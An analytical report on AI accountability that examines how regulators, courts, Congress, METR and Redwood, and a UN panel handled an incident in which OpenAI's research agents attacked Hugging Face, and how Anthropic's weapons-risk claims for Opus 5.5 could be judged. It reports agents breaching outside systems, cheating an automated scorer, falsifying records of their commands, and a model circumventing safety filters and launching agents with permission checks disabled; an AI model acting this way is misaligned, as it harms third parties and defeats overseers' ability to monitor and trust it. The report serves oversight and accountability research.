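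The Act may not have applied to the test at all. OpenAI never intended to release the research model, so the exemption for models that have not reached the market may cover it. Hardwareluxx points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. The test fits that definition poorly, because OpenAI was trying to keep its agents inside the laboratory.

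According to Punto Informatico, a Commission official gave a different answer, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Many people would consider this fair, because the Commission would not have to supervise every experiment and a company could not avoid the rules by describing an attack on someone else's computers as research.

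As a reading of the law, the official's view is less secure. The exemption depends on whether the company has put the model on the market, and does not mention where the effects of a test are felt. A court might also ask how a rule that did not apply to OpenAI on 7 July, when it restarted the tests, could apply a few days later because of something its agents did. The official's view also has a practical drawback, because the Commission could step in only after a test environment had failed, too late for its requirements to prevent that escape.

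The Commission has other arguments, including the duty in Article 55 to deal with risks from development. It would also have a simpler case over GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was already selling that model in the EU in July, though only about 5 per cent of the activity came from it. OpenAI could object that the Commission had no power to fine developers until 2 August, almost three weeks after the attack. The duties had applied for nearly a year when the attack happened, so the dispute would be more about penalties than about what OpenAI was supposed to do.

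### Police and courts

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

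The main American federal law on computer crime punishes people who intentionally gain access to a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor cannot charge an agent, so they would have to show that somebody at OpenAI intended the break-in. The advice of 27 June suggests at most that staff were careless about agents that were already misusing OpenAI's own systems, not that anyone wanted them to attack another company.

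A civil suit by Hugging Face would have better prospects. Unlike Tamlyn Hunt, who tried to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii, the company can point to an injury that has already happened and a defendant that admits its agents caused it. It could argue that a careful developer would have stopped the test in June. Courts often restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so the company might have to rely on other grounds as well. But if the case reached discovery, Hugging Face's lawyers could demand the internal messages from 27 June and question the people who wrote them, which none of the outside forums is known to have done.

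The two known lawsuits that bear on the incident, Iowa's and the San Francisco nonprofits', make claims that go well beyond it, and both are at an early stage. According to ECO, Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told journalists in November that several American states were investigating.

California's frontier AI law may not have required OpenAI to report the incident to the state, because nobody was physically hurt. But the law also requires a report when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Some of the agents tampered with records of what they had done, so the state could argue that this provision applied. These reports are exempt from public-records requests, which makes it hard for outsiders to learn whether OpenAI filed one.

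### Letters from Congress

On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and 22 wrote to Anthropic. They asked OpenAI how it had monitored its agents and whether any had evaded its controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). Reuters had reported that OpenAI had switched off monitoring during earlier tests. The letters contained 23 numbered questions, to be answered by 24 August. One was whether a model had left instructions to help a later model escape (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*).

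OpenAI had no legal duty to reply. The Democrats were in the minority, so they could not hold a hearing or issue a subpoena. They sent a third letter to the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, asking for public hearings at which chief executives would testify under oath. Johnson had met Sam Altman in June and called the meeting very good and productive. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered the 23 questions. Its technical report came out two days after the deadline and covered some of the same topics, but OpenAI chose what to include.

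The Senate inquiry has more authority because Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, chairs a subcommittee that oversees disaster management. In a letter of 9 September, he asked 16 questions and demanded records about how the company handles misbehaving agents, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. He set a deadline of 1 October. Hawley could not issue a subpoena on his own, but he might get one with his colleagues' support. Federal law also makes it a crime to lie in an investigation carried out under a committee's authority, which probably covers answers to Hawley but not to the House Democrats.

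In his letter, Hawley already called it "reckless" to continue the tests after detecting the agents' behaviour, CNA reports. He based this partly on METR's investigation, but MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* notes that METR had not examined when OpenAI found out. OpenAI's own report supports his view better because it describes the 27 June alert and the advice to carry on. Whether continuing was reckless depends on what the on-call staff knew that day, which the records he requested might show.

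When journalists asked OpenAI about the investigation, a spokesman said the company had already published a detailed report, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. OpenAI's response to Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat who wanted federal cybersecurity agencies to have access to information about its models, was the same. It is unclear whether Hawley received the documents he asked for.

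When Democrats take over the committees in January, Hawley will lose his chairmanship, and his investigation may end unless his successor continues it. The House Democrats who wrote in August will be in the majority and could then require answers to the same questions, almost six months after OpenAI's announcement. In the Medicare case, by contrast, an Australian committee backed by a government majority questioned an OpenAI executive 13 days after the public learned of the breach.

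### METR and Redwood's investigation

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, METR urged AI companies to keep systematic records of such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. The Decoder reports that METR wanted these investigations to explain what drove the agents' behaviour and how training had produced it. OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate, but on narrower terms.

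METR sent two of its staff, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit but invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, so they spent six days on its premises. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and spoke to OpenAI staff.

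The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task, and they then spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, an agent had made it appear that it had run a different command. Greenblatt describes the examples found as easily noticed tests, and says that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but a developer that relies on the same records to supervise its models should worry that agents falsified them.

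OpenAI limited the investigation to 7 to 13 July, which excluded the first message board, the alert of 27 June and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also ruled out any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators therefore explained what the agents had done but could not consider whether the company had behaved reasonably. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out and did not check it.

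They also could not run experiments on the research model, which OpenAI had withdrawn from its own researchers too. Testing it in slightly different situations might have shown whether it would attack other companies for other reasons. Hawley objected to this restriction and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details about the model. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reprints METR's statement that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report noted. Hawley and METR may both be right, because a detail can matter to a senator investigating the company without affecting a conclusion about a week of agents' behaviour.

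The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they used OpenAI's models to analyse most of it, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. At least once, a model doing the analysis described an agent's malicious act in misleadingly mild terms, and a person had to correct it. The investigators found no sign that this was deliberate. But an independent investigation of a more serious incident would need models from another company, or far more time.

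OpenAI also hired specialists, including the security firm CrowdStrike. They worked for OpenAI and its lawyers, so they were advisers rather than a forum. They confirmed OpenAI's findings, which is some evidence that the technical account is accurate, but readers cannot see what they told the company in private.

### The UN panel's brief

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 to assess the evidence for governments. Its first brief on a particular subject, published on 21 September, was about this incident. According to a summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel found that no person had directed the agents' individual steps, and that engineers had seen unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until July. The panel treated the incident as an early warning of one way people could lose control of AI.

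The panel concluded that stopping these agents gives no assurance that people could keep control of more capable ones. Whether they could is the question that matters most for catastrophic risk, and neither the AI Office nor the METR team had made a judgement on it. The panel's reasoning is sound, because safeguards that failed against today's agents are poor evidence of safety against better ones. But the incident alone cannot show how likely a worse failure is.

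The panel has no power to inspect a developer or demand its records, so it had to rely largely on what OpenAI and METR had published about what happened inside OpenAI's systems. It also could not make OpenAI respond. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, spoke at the same Security Council briefing as Altman two days later but could not question him.

### What each forum learned and could do

The table counts days from OpenAI's announcement on 21 July.

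| Forum | Why OpenAI had to answer | What the forum received | Who asked questions | What it judged | What followed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's managers and board** | Employment and company rules | Internal records | OpenAI's staff; the board's questions are not public | Earlier signals could have prompted an earlier response | Model withdrawn, tests stopped, new rules on alerts | From −2 |
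| **EU AI Office** | AI Act, though lawyers dispute that it applies | Incident reports, voluntary documents, answers to general questions | The office's staff | The voluntary documents were insufficient | More questions | 10 to 108 |
| **Police and courts** | Criminal and civil law | Hugging Face's complaint; filings in wider lawsuits | Unclear | No known ruling on the incident | Iowa's and the nonprofits' suits continue | −5 to 114 |
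| **House Democrats** | No legal duty | OpenAI's public report; unclear whether it replied | 29 members | No finding about OpenAI | Call for hearings | 20 |
| **Hawley's subcommittee** | No legal duty without a subpoena | Public reports; unclear whether it got the documents | Hawley | He called the decision to continue "reckless" | Investigation opened | 50 |
| **METR and Redwood** | Agreement with OpenAI | About 1,300 transcripts and conversations with staff | Three investigators | How and why the agents attacked | Public report, which Hawley then used | 36 |
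| **UN panel** | No duty | Mainly published accounts | Nobody could question OpenAI formally | Success this time is no assurance about stronger systems | Brief to governments | 62 |

OpenAI's own staff learned the most. Among outsiders, the three investigators from METR and Redwood learned the most about the agents, because they could read the agents' reasoning directly, but they learned much less about OpenAI. The best public evidence against the company is its decision to let the test continue in June, which it disclosed in its own report. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing this, but no outsider is known to have checked whether its account of the decision is complete.

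Of the bodies that have questioned OpenAI about the incident, the AI Office has the strongest powers, since it can fine the company and restrict its models in Europe. A court could order damages or stop an activity, but only if somebody brings and proves a suitable case. METR can publish its findings, and the UN panel can issue warnings. Congress can pass a law, and in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The bill would affect every developer, so it is hardly a judgement on OpenAI's conduct.

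All the outside forums relied on OpenAI for information to some extent, the UN panel and Congress most of all. The AI Office has the power to do more than ask questions but had not yet used it. METR and Redwood had raw records to work from, but OpenAI had chosen the week they came from. Only Hugging Face had independent evidence of the attack on its systems, in its own logs, but these could not be used to establish what OpenAI's staff had known beforehand.

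Several of the seven elements of accountability were missing. OpenAI had no obligation to answer to the House Democrats or the UN panel, and METR had neither the right to ask about the company's conduct nor the power to impose consequences. The AI Office may have all seven elements if the Act applies, but it had not yet passed judgement on that conduct. Superiors at OpenAI could question and discipline their staff, and presumably did, but the public cannot see the result. No outside forum is known to have questioned the people who made the June decision, heard their reasons and ruled on whether it was acceptable.

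We cannot tell from one case whether this pattern is typical. The AI Office gained its powers 12 days after OpenAI's announcement, so its slowness may reflect how new it was as much as how it works. OpenAI's openness may also be unusual. The victim had already gone public and kept good logs, and a developer whose agents did unnoticed damage would have less reason to come forward. The incident also did limited harm. If it had shut down a hospital, courts and governments might have acted within days, and OpenAI might have told METR much less.

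## Which forum can judge which part of a catastrophic-risk claim

Most catastrophic-risk claims concern events that have not happened and may never happen, so investigators cannot study them as they could the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic made such a claim when it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, having found that the model reached the company's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not its second.

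### Six questions in one claim

A model reaches the first threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expert talent needed to develop a new one. These definitions come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company had released three weeks earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 adds that the company released the new model with the same expanded biological safeguards as two of its predecessors.

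Anyone who wants to know whether the release was safe enough has to answer six questions:

1. **Capability:** Can the model really not replace a rare weapons expert?
2. **Safeguards:** Do they stop people from getting the CB-1 help that the model could give?
3. **Unobserved behaviour:** Does the model act the same way when nobody is testing it?
4. **Likelihood and size of the harm:** How probable is an attack that the model makes possible, and how many people would it kill?
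5. **Acceptability:** Should people put up with the risk that remains?
6. **Rules:** Did Anthropic follow its own policy and the law?

The finding on the two thresholds answers only the first of these questions. It makes the second more pressing, because Anthropic treats the model as able to help an amateur and relies on the safeguards to stop it from doing so.

Anthropic breaks up some of its own arguments in a similar way. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight numbered claims to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe of their own accord. A reader can accept one of these claims, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and still doubt another, that the company has thought of enough of the ways things could go wrong.

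### What outsiders confirmed

In the summary of the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic writes that external testing of the model's ability to speed up AI research produced consistent findings, but the paragraph on weapons mentions no outside test.

METR (2026) examined the model's effect on AI research. It had ten business days of access to the model, used five tasks and let Anthropic review and edit its summary. METR stated that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies and that it had not assessed the model's alignment. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design as outside evaluators. A reader of the announcement could easily assume that the two organisations had together checked every major risk.

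The closest thing to outside confirmation of the weapons finding concerns Mythos 5.1 rather than Opus 5.5. Anthropic reached its conclusion about Opus 5.5 partly by comparing the two models. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in the tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that had ruled out CB-2 for Mythos 5.1. If Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5.1, it is probably wrong about Opus 5.5 too.

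*Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent assessment on the forum LessWrong, agreed that Mythos 5.1 was unlikely to have reached CB-2. The reviewers had only the evidence Anthropic had published, so they could confirm that the conclusion followed from it, but not that the evidence was complete or correct.

The reviewers also thought there was too little evidence. Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on the opinions of human experts, possibly fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. In an automated test on designing RNA sequences, the reviewers estimated that human participants had between two and ten times the model's resources, so the model might have done better with a larger budget. They were most troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no third-party assessment of chemical and biological risk before the release, although it had given outsiders a nearly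 final version of the model to test for other risks. Anthropic held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty".

SecureBio has the right expertise, but the August risk report it is reviewing covers the period up to 15 July. Even a favourable review would therefore not confirm what Anthropic found about Opus 5.5 in September.

### Five conditions for a good judge

To judge any of the six questions well, a forum needs access to the evidence and the competence to tell good evidence from bad. It needs independence, so that nobody with an interest in the answer controls its work. It also needs enough time to reach a conclusion while the conclusion is still useful, and standing to speak for the people at risk.

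A forum may have most of these and still be the wrong judge. METR had non-public evidence and more than seven weeks for its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that AI research was a good early indicator of whether a model could automate other dangerous research. METR thought this was probably right but did not investigate it deeply, because it lacked expertise in fields such as biological and chemical weapons.

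Standing to speak for the people at risk matters much more in deciding whether a risk is acceptable than in determining whether a model can design a pathogen. If a test shows that the model can, the result is equally true whoever ran the test.

The table matches each question to the forum best able to judge it in early December 2026.

| Question | Best-placed forum | Access | Competence | Independence | Time | Standing |
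|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Specialist evaluators, with government institutes for weapons | By the developer's invitation | Good on software, scarce on weapons | Weakened by dependence on invitations | Often days or weeks | Weak, but matters little |
| **Safeguards** | Evaluators and the EU AI Office | Open for public models; internal systems need permission or legal powers | Good | Good when outsiders test the public model | Must be continuous, because safeguards change | AI Office has it within the EU |
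| **Unobserved behaviour** | Embedded evaluators | Needs logs, training records and staff | Very few people, and immature methods | Depends on the agreement | Months | Weak, but matters little |
| **Likelihood and size of the harm** | A panel of specialists and forecasters | Needs intelligence on attackers as well as test results | Nobody has a proven record | Possible with public funding | Months, with hardly any feedback | Weak |
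| **Acceptability** | Legislatures | Depends on answers to the first four questions | Needs little technical skill once it has those answers | Exposed to party interest and donors | Slow | Strong, but only for their own voters |
| **Rules** | Regulators and courts | Can compel records | Strong on law | Fairly strong | Usually after release | Strong within their territory |

### What tests and records can settle

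An expert reviewer can find weaknesses in the evidence for a capability claim even when the claim is right. Anthropic's February finding that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research was based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. On the most important question, the lowest available answer was a probability below 50 per cent. An employee who thought the chance was 40 per cent would therefore have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

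METR agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's evidence established this. METR based its own view partly on the fact that people had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. Evaluators can't safely wait for that kind of evidence about weapons, because the first sign of danger might be an outbreak.

Even generous access may not produce a clear measurement. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and let it read the model's raw reasoning. But METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's score depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues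 (2026) concluded in November that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

Tests that outsiders can repeat cover only part of the evidence on weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that, in an earlier set of model cards, question sets that a computer can grade made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Outsiders can run these again if they have the questions. They can't easily repeat a conversation between a model and one of the few people who know how to develop a new weapon, and Anthropic's judgement on CB-2 depends mostly on such experts.

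Outsiders can test the safeguards on a public model without permission. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 biology prompts, ranging from harmless questions to the few topics that SecureBio thinks developers should restrict. SecureBio now runs them regularly on models from ten developers, because the same model can respond differently on different days. In early November, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 per cent. A system card could not have included this change, because it describes how safeguards performed at launch.

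These prompts would not have revealed a much more serious lapse. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access through these platforms, which produced about 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted these people, often without checks that could stop even a would-be attacker with basic skills.

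The setting that turned off the filters had also turned off the logging, so Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the original transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety exercises. An embedded evaluator or a regulator who could inspect internal settings might have found the gap much earlier, but someone testing the public product could not have.

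Finding out how a model behaves when nobody is testing it is even harder. Anthropic's automated audit puts Claude through thousands of simulated scenarios. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three thousand tests without a failure would rule out a rate above one in 1,000 at that confidence level. A model with a failure rate of one in 1,000 could still fail 100,000 times in 100 million conversations. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure.

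The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in real use. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85 per cent less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. That is a real improvement if the model did not know it was being tested. Anthropic also acknowledges that current evaluations cannot find every potential failure before release.

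Records of real use can help. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters and, very rarely, starting other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs it monitored. But the company also found the model unusually good at completing covert side tasks without detection, so the true figure could be higher. Checking it would require the logs, so embedded evaluators are better placed than outside testers to judge this question.

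Regulators and courts are well suited to judging whether Anthropic followed the rules, because they can demand the records and compare them with the rule without having to predict anything. They need to check which version of the rule applied, since Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in August, a few weeks before it found that Opus 5.5 fell short of it. The company may have had good reasons for the change, but a finding that it complied would be more informative if the forum had also asked for them. Constantin reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside audit but had not done so by mid-August.

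### How well can experts estimate the danger?

Even a perfect measurement of what Opus 5.5 can do would not be enough to estimate how likely an attack is, because that also depends on how many people want to carry one out, whether they can get the materials and whether they succeed in the laboratory. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* explains that estimates rest on limited evidence because no AI-enabled biological attack has happened yet. It quotes David Manheim, founder of a research group on resilience, as saying that most people don't want to commit terrorism. But CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported in September that Anthropic had blocked scientists who used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

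The Forecasting Research Institute, an American research organisation, tested whether experts agree more after hearing each other's arguments. It ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 80 experts, including specialists in AI, biology, nuclear weapons and climate, and 89 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions about shorter-term events. They made forecasts alone, then in teams, and later exchanged arguments across the two groups. The organisers offered prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy, because forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked for decades.

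The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe from AI** | 12% | 2.1% | About 6 |
| **Human extinction from AI** | 3% | 0.38% | About 8 |
| **Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen** | 3% | 0.8% | About 4 |
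| **Human extinction from an engineered pathogen** | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |

Four months of discussion barely narrowed the gap between the groups. The institute tried again in 2023, asking 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical to spend eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. Both groups thought serious harm from AI much more likely over the next thousand years, so part of the dispute was about timing.

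By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. On four measures of that progress, the experts had given an average probability of about 25 per cent to what actually happened, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent. The experts had put the chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters at 2.3 per cent. But neither group was clearly more accurate across all the questions that the institute could check, and an accurate forecast about a mathematics competition doesn't show that the same forecaster is right about extinction.

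Larger surveys have not produced a reliable estimate of catastrophic risk from AI. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median answer was 5 per cent. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent. The second outcome is narrower, so it can't be more likely than the first. Different researchers answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many answers depended more on the wording than on a settled estimate.

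A later panel is more relevant to Opus 5.5. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the yearly chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. In the 2025 results, the median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent if an AI could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4 per cent if orders for synthetic DNA also had to be screened and models had stronger safeguards.

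Most of the experts had expected AI to need at least another five years to reach that level, but further tests suggested that a model available in 2025 had already reached it. The panel was wrong about the part of the question that someone could check, which is a reason to be cautious about its estimate of the risk, though the experts may understand epidemics better than they understand AI. Their answers are probably most useful for comparing policies, because an expert who overestimates the danger with safeguards is likely to overestimate it without them too.

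### An invented example of an acceptable risk

Suppose that experts put the chance that a model will lead to an attack killing a million people at one in 10,000 a year. These numbers are invented. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the size of the loss:

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 deaths a year.

Now suppose some experts think the chance is ten times lower and others think it is ten times higher. The expected number of deaths is then 10 or 1,000 a year. The gaps in the persuasion tournament were often about this size. More research might narrow the disagreement.

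Even if all the experts agreed on 100 expected deaths a year, that would not show the risk was acceptable. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a one in a million yearly risk of death as broadly acceptable for an individual. If the victims could be anyone among the world's 8.2 billion people, each person's yearly risk is about one in 82 million, which makes the model very safe by that standard.

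The same agency has another standard for accidents that kill many people at once. For a single industrial site, an accident that kills 50 or more should be no more likely than one in 5,000 a year. If the permitted chance falls in proportion as the number of deaths rises, an accident that kills a million should be no more likely than one in 100 million a year. The risk from the model in the example is 10,000 times that limit.

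Both calculations are correct, but they differ because one is based on the danger to each person and the other treats a large disaster as a separate concern. Some people would go further and say losing a million lives at once is worse than losing them one at a time, since it could also destroy a city or a government. The Netherlands has used a rule for industrial sites under which ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely. Applied to the British starting point, that rule would permit a million deaths only once in 2 trillion years. An engineer can work out what each rule implies but can't determine from the data which one to adopt.

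If the model were also expected to save 200 lives a year through medical research, someone who simply counted lives would release it. Someone else might object, even if it saved 2,000, that the people it endangered were not the people it saved and had not been asked to accept the risk.

Precautions have drawbacks too. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, complains that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 would block questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. It also quotes Dario Amodei's proposal that government should be able to block a model if, in light of outside assessment, it presents "unacceptable risks". Assessors can help estimate the risks, but the government would have to decide which are unacceptable.

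### When having to answer improves judgement

Whether a forum makes a developer's staff think more carefully depends partly on how it questions them. In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed decades of experiments on people who had to justify their judgements to someone else. Accountability sometimes reduced bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made bias worse.

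Accountability was most likely to encourage careful, self-critical thinking when people learned before forming an opinion that they would have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they did not know. The audience also had to be well informed, interested in accuracy, more concerned with how people reached their judgement than with a particular result, and entitled to ask for an explanation. People who knew what the audience wanted to hear tended to agree with it, and those who had already committed themselves to a view tended to look for reasons they had been right.

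Anthropic's employee survey met few of these conditions. The 16 employees learned from its title and opening lines that the survey would help to rule a safety threshold in or out. Anthropic then followed up only with the five who at first gave answers other than the lowest probability. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but noted that following up only with employees whose answers implied more danger could bias the results towards safety. An outsider who followed up with a random selection would have avoided that problem.

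A congressional hearing after an incident also meets few of the conditions. The executives have already made their decision, and they usually know what the committee members think of it. An evaluator who asks for the company's reasoning before it decides on a release is more likely to improve the decision.

Most of the experiments Lerner and Tetlock reviewed took place in laboratories, and later studies have qualified their advice about process. Bart de Langhe and colleagues (2011) compared people who had to justify how they reached a judgement with people who answered only for its accuracy. Those who had to justify their process did better in simple tasks, where people could add up the effects of each piece of information, but not in complex tasks, where the effect of one piece depended on another. Catastrophic risk is more like the complex tasks, because a dangerous capability matters much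 more when the safeguards fail and an attacker notices.

Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) ran a longer test in a forecasting tournament on world events. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people to answer for their accuracy, their reasoning, both or neither. Over ten months, forecasters who answered for either or both did better than those who answered for neither, and those who answered for accuracy did better than those who answered for reasoning. Forecasters who answered for their reasoning were better at sharing what they knew, which helped others make good predictions. Those who answered for both had some of the advantages of each group.

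World events gave those forecasters regular feedback, but a developer can't learn much from waiting for a catastrophe. Forums could instead judge its staff on predictions about sooner events, such as whether outsiders will break a new safeguard within three months. Someone who is often wrong about safeguards deserves less trust about the dangers those safeguards are meant to prevent, though a good record on safeguards would not prove that they could predict an attack.

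### Who may decide for the people at risk

Forecasting skill doesn't give anyone the right to accept a risk for others. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane, 2005) distinguishes two views of who has that right. In the delegation model, the powerful answer to the people who entrusted them with power, and in the participation model they answer to the people their actions affect.

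They use the distinction to explain why arguments about the World Bank made no progress. The Bank's officials felt accountable because they answered to their superiors and to the governments that had set up the Bank. Campaigners called it unaccountable because it did not answer to the poor people its projects affected. Each side was right by its own standard, so agreeing that the Bank should be more accountable would not have settled the dispute.

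Frontier developers are in a similar position. Anthropic answers to its shareholders and directors under the standard of delegation, because they gave its managers their authority. But a pandemic would also kill people who have never bought a share or used Claude, and the standard of participation entitles them to an answer too.

Grant and Keohane also distinguish between agents, who should do what they are told, and trustees, who use their own judgement to serve the purpose they were given. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust resembles the second arrangement. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company, so they are freer than shareholders to consider the public's interests. But the public did not appoint them and can't remove them, so people at risk have to rely on the trustees' judgement.

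A national legislature has a stronger claim to speak for the public, though only for part of it. About 4 per cent of the world's people live in the United States. In the invented example, if the 100 expected deaths were spread evenly across the world, a member of Congress who considered only Americans would count about four of them. Much of the money and many of the jobs from American AI companies would stay in the country, so Congress could reasonably approve a risk on Americans' behalf even if the expected harm to people elsewhere far outweighed the benefits to them.

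The American government can also cut foreigners off from a model without consulting them. According to the biologist's guest post, Anthropic took down Fable 5 after the government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Foreign users had no vote on whether the restriction was worth the loss of access, and they have none on the risks the government allows.

Critics of the participation model point out that it is hard to say who is affected. The political philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that who is affected often depends on the decision itself, so nobody can list the voters before the vote. He proposed including everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in many cases would mean nearly everyone. That seems excessive for a local planning dispute, but it fairly describes the people at risk from a pandemic that could reach any country. However, there is no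 world parliament in which they could vote.

People abroad could still have some influence through their governments, which could send experts to an international panel, demand the same information that American officials receive, or agree with the United States on a limit to the risk. Governments that do not answer to their own people would represent them poorly, and a panel that governments could ignore would let them express their views but give them no power. Even so, an outside reviewer could correct one likely error of a national legislature by asking whether a developer had counted deaths in other countries.

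Bovens's three standards lead to different judgments of Anthropic's decision to release Opus 5.5. The democratic standard is whether elected bodies can monitor and change what the company does, and the answer depends on where someone lives. Europeans can ask their representatives to press the European Commission, which can restrict the model in the EU. Most people in Africa and Asia have elected nobody with comparable power over Anthropic.

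The constitutional standard is whether the arrangement restrains abuse of power. Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran most of the tests and decided to release the model. In October, after that decision, the company gave METR the right to publish its findings about Anthropic without approval, which is a useful restraint.

Anthropic does better by the learning standard, which is whether answering to others makes the company better at its job. It disclosed the eleven months without filters, and after recent incidents it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR's criticism of the employee survey gave the company specific ways to improve its next one, such as adding an answer option for a chance below 1 per cent. Such changes could make people safer in every country, including those whose governments had no part in deciding how much risk Anthropic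 could take.

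## Joining expert judgement to the power to act

METR could tell Anthropic how to improve its survey but could not have held back a model. The people best able to judge a danger often lack the authority to act on it, and the officials who have that authority often need help judging the danger. Scholars disagree about why NASA's experts failed to prevent the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which is probably the most closely studied case of this problem.

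### Two explanations of the Challenger accident

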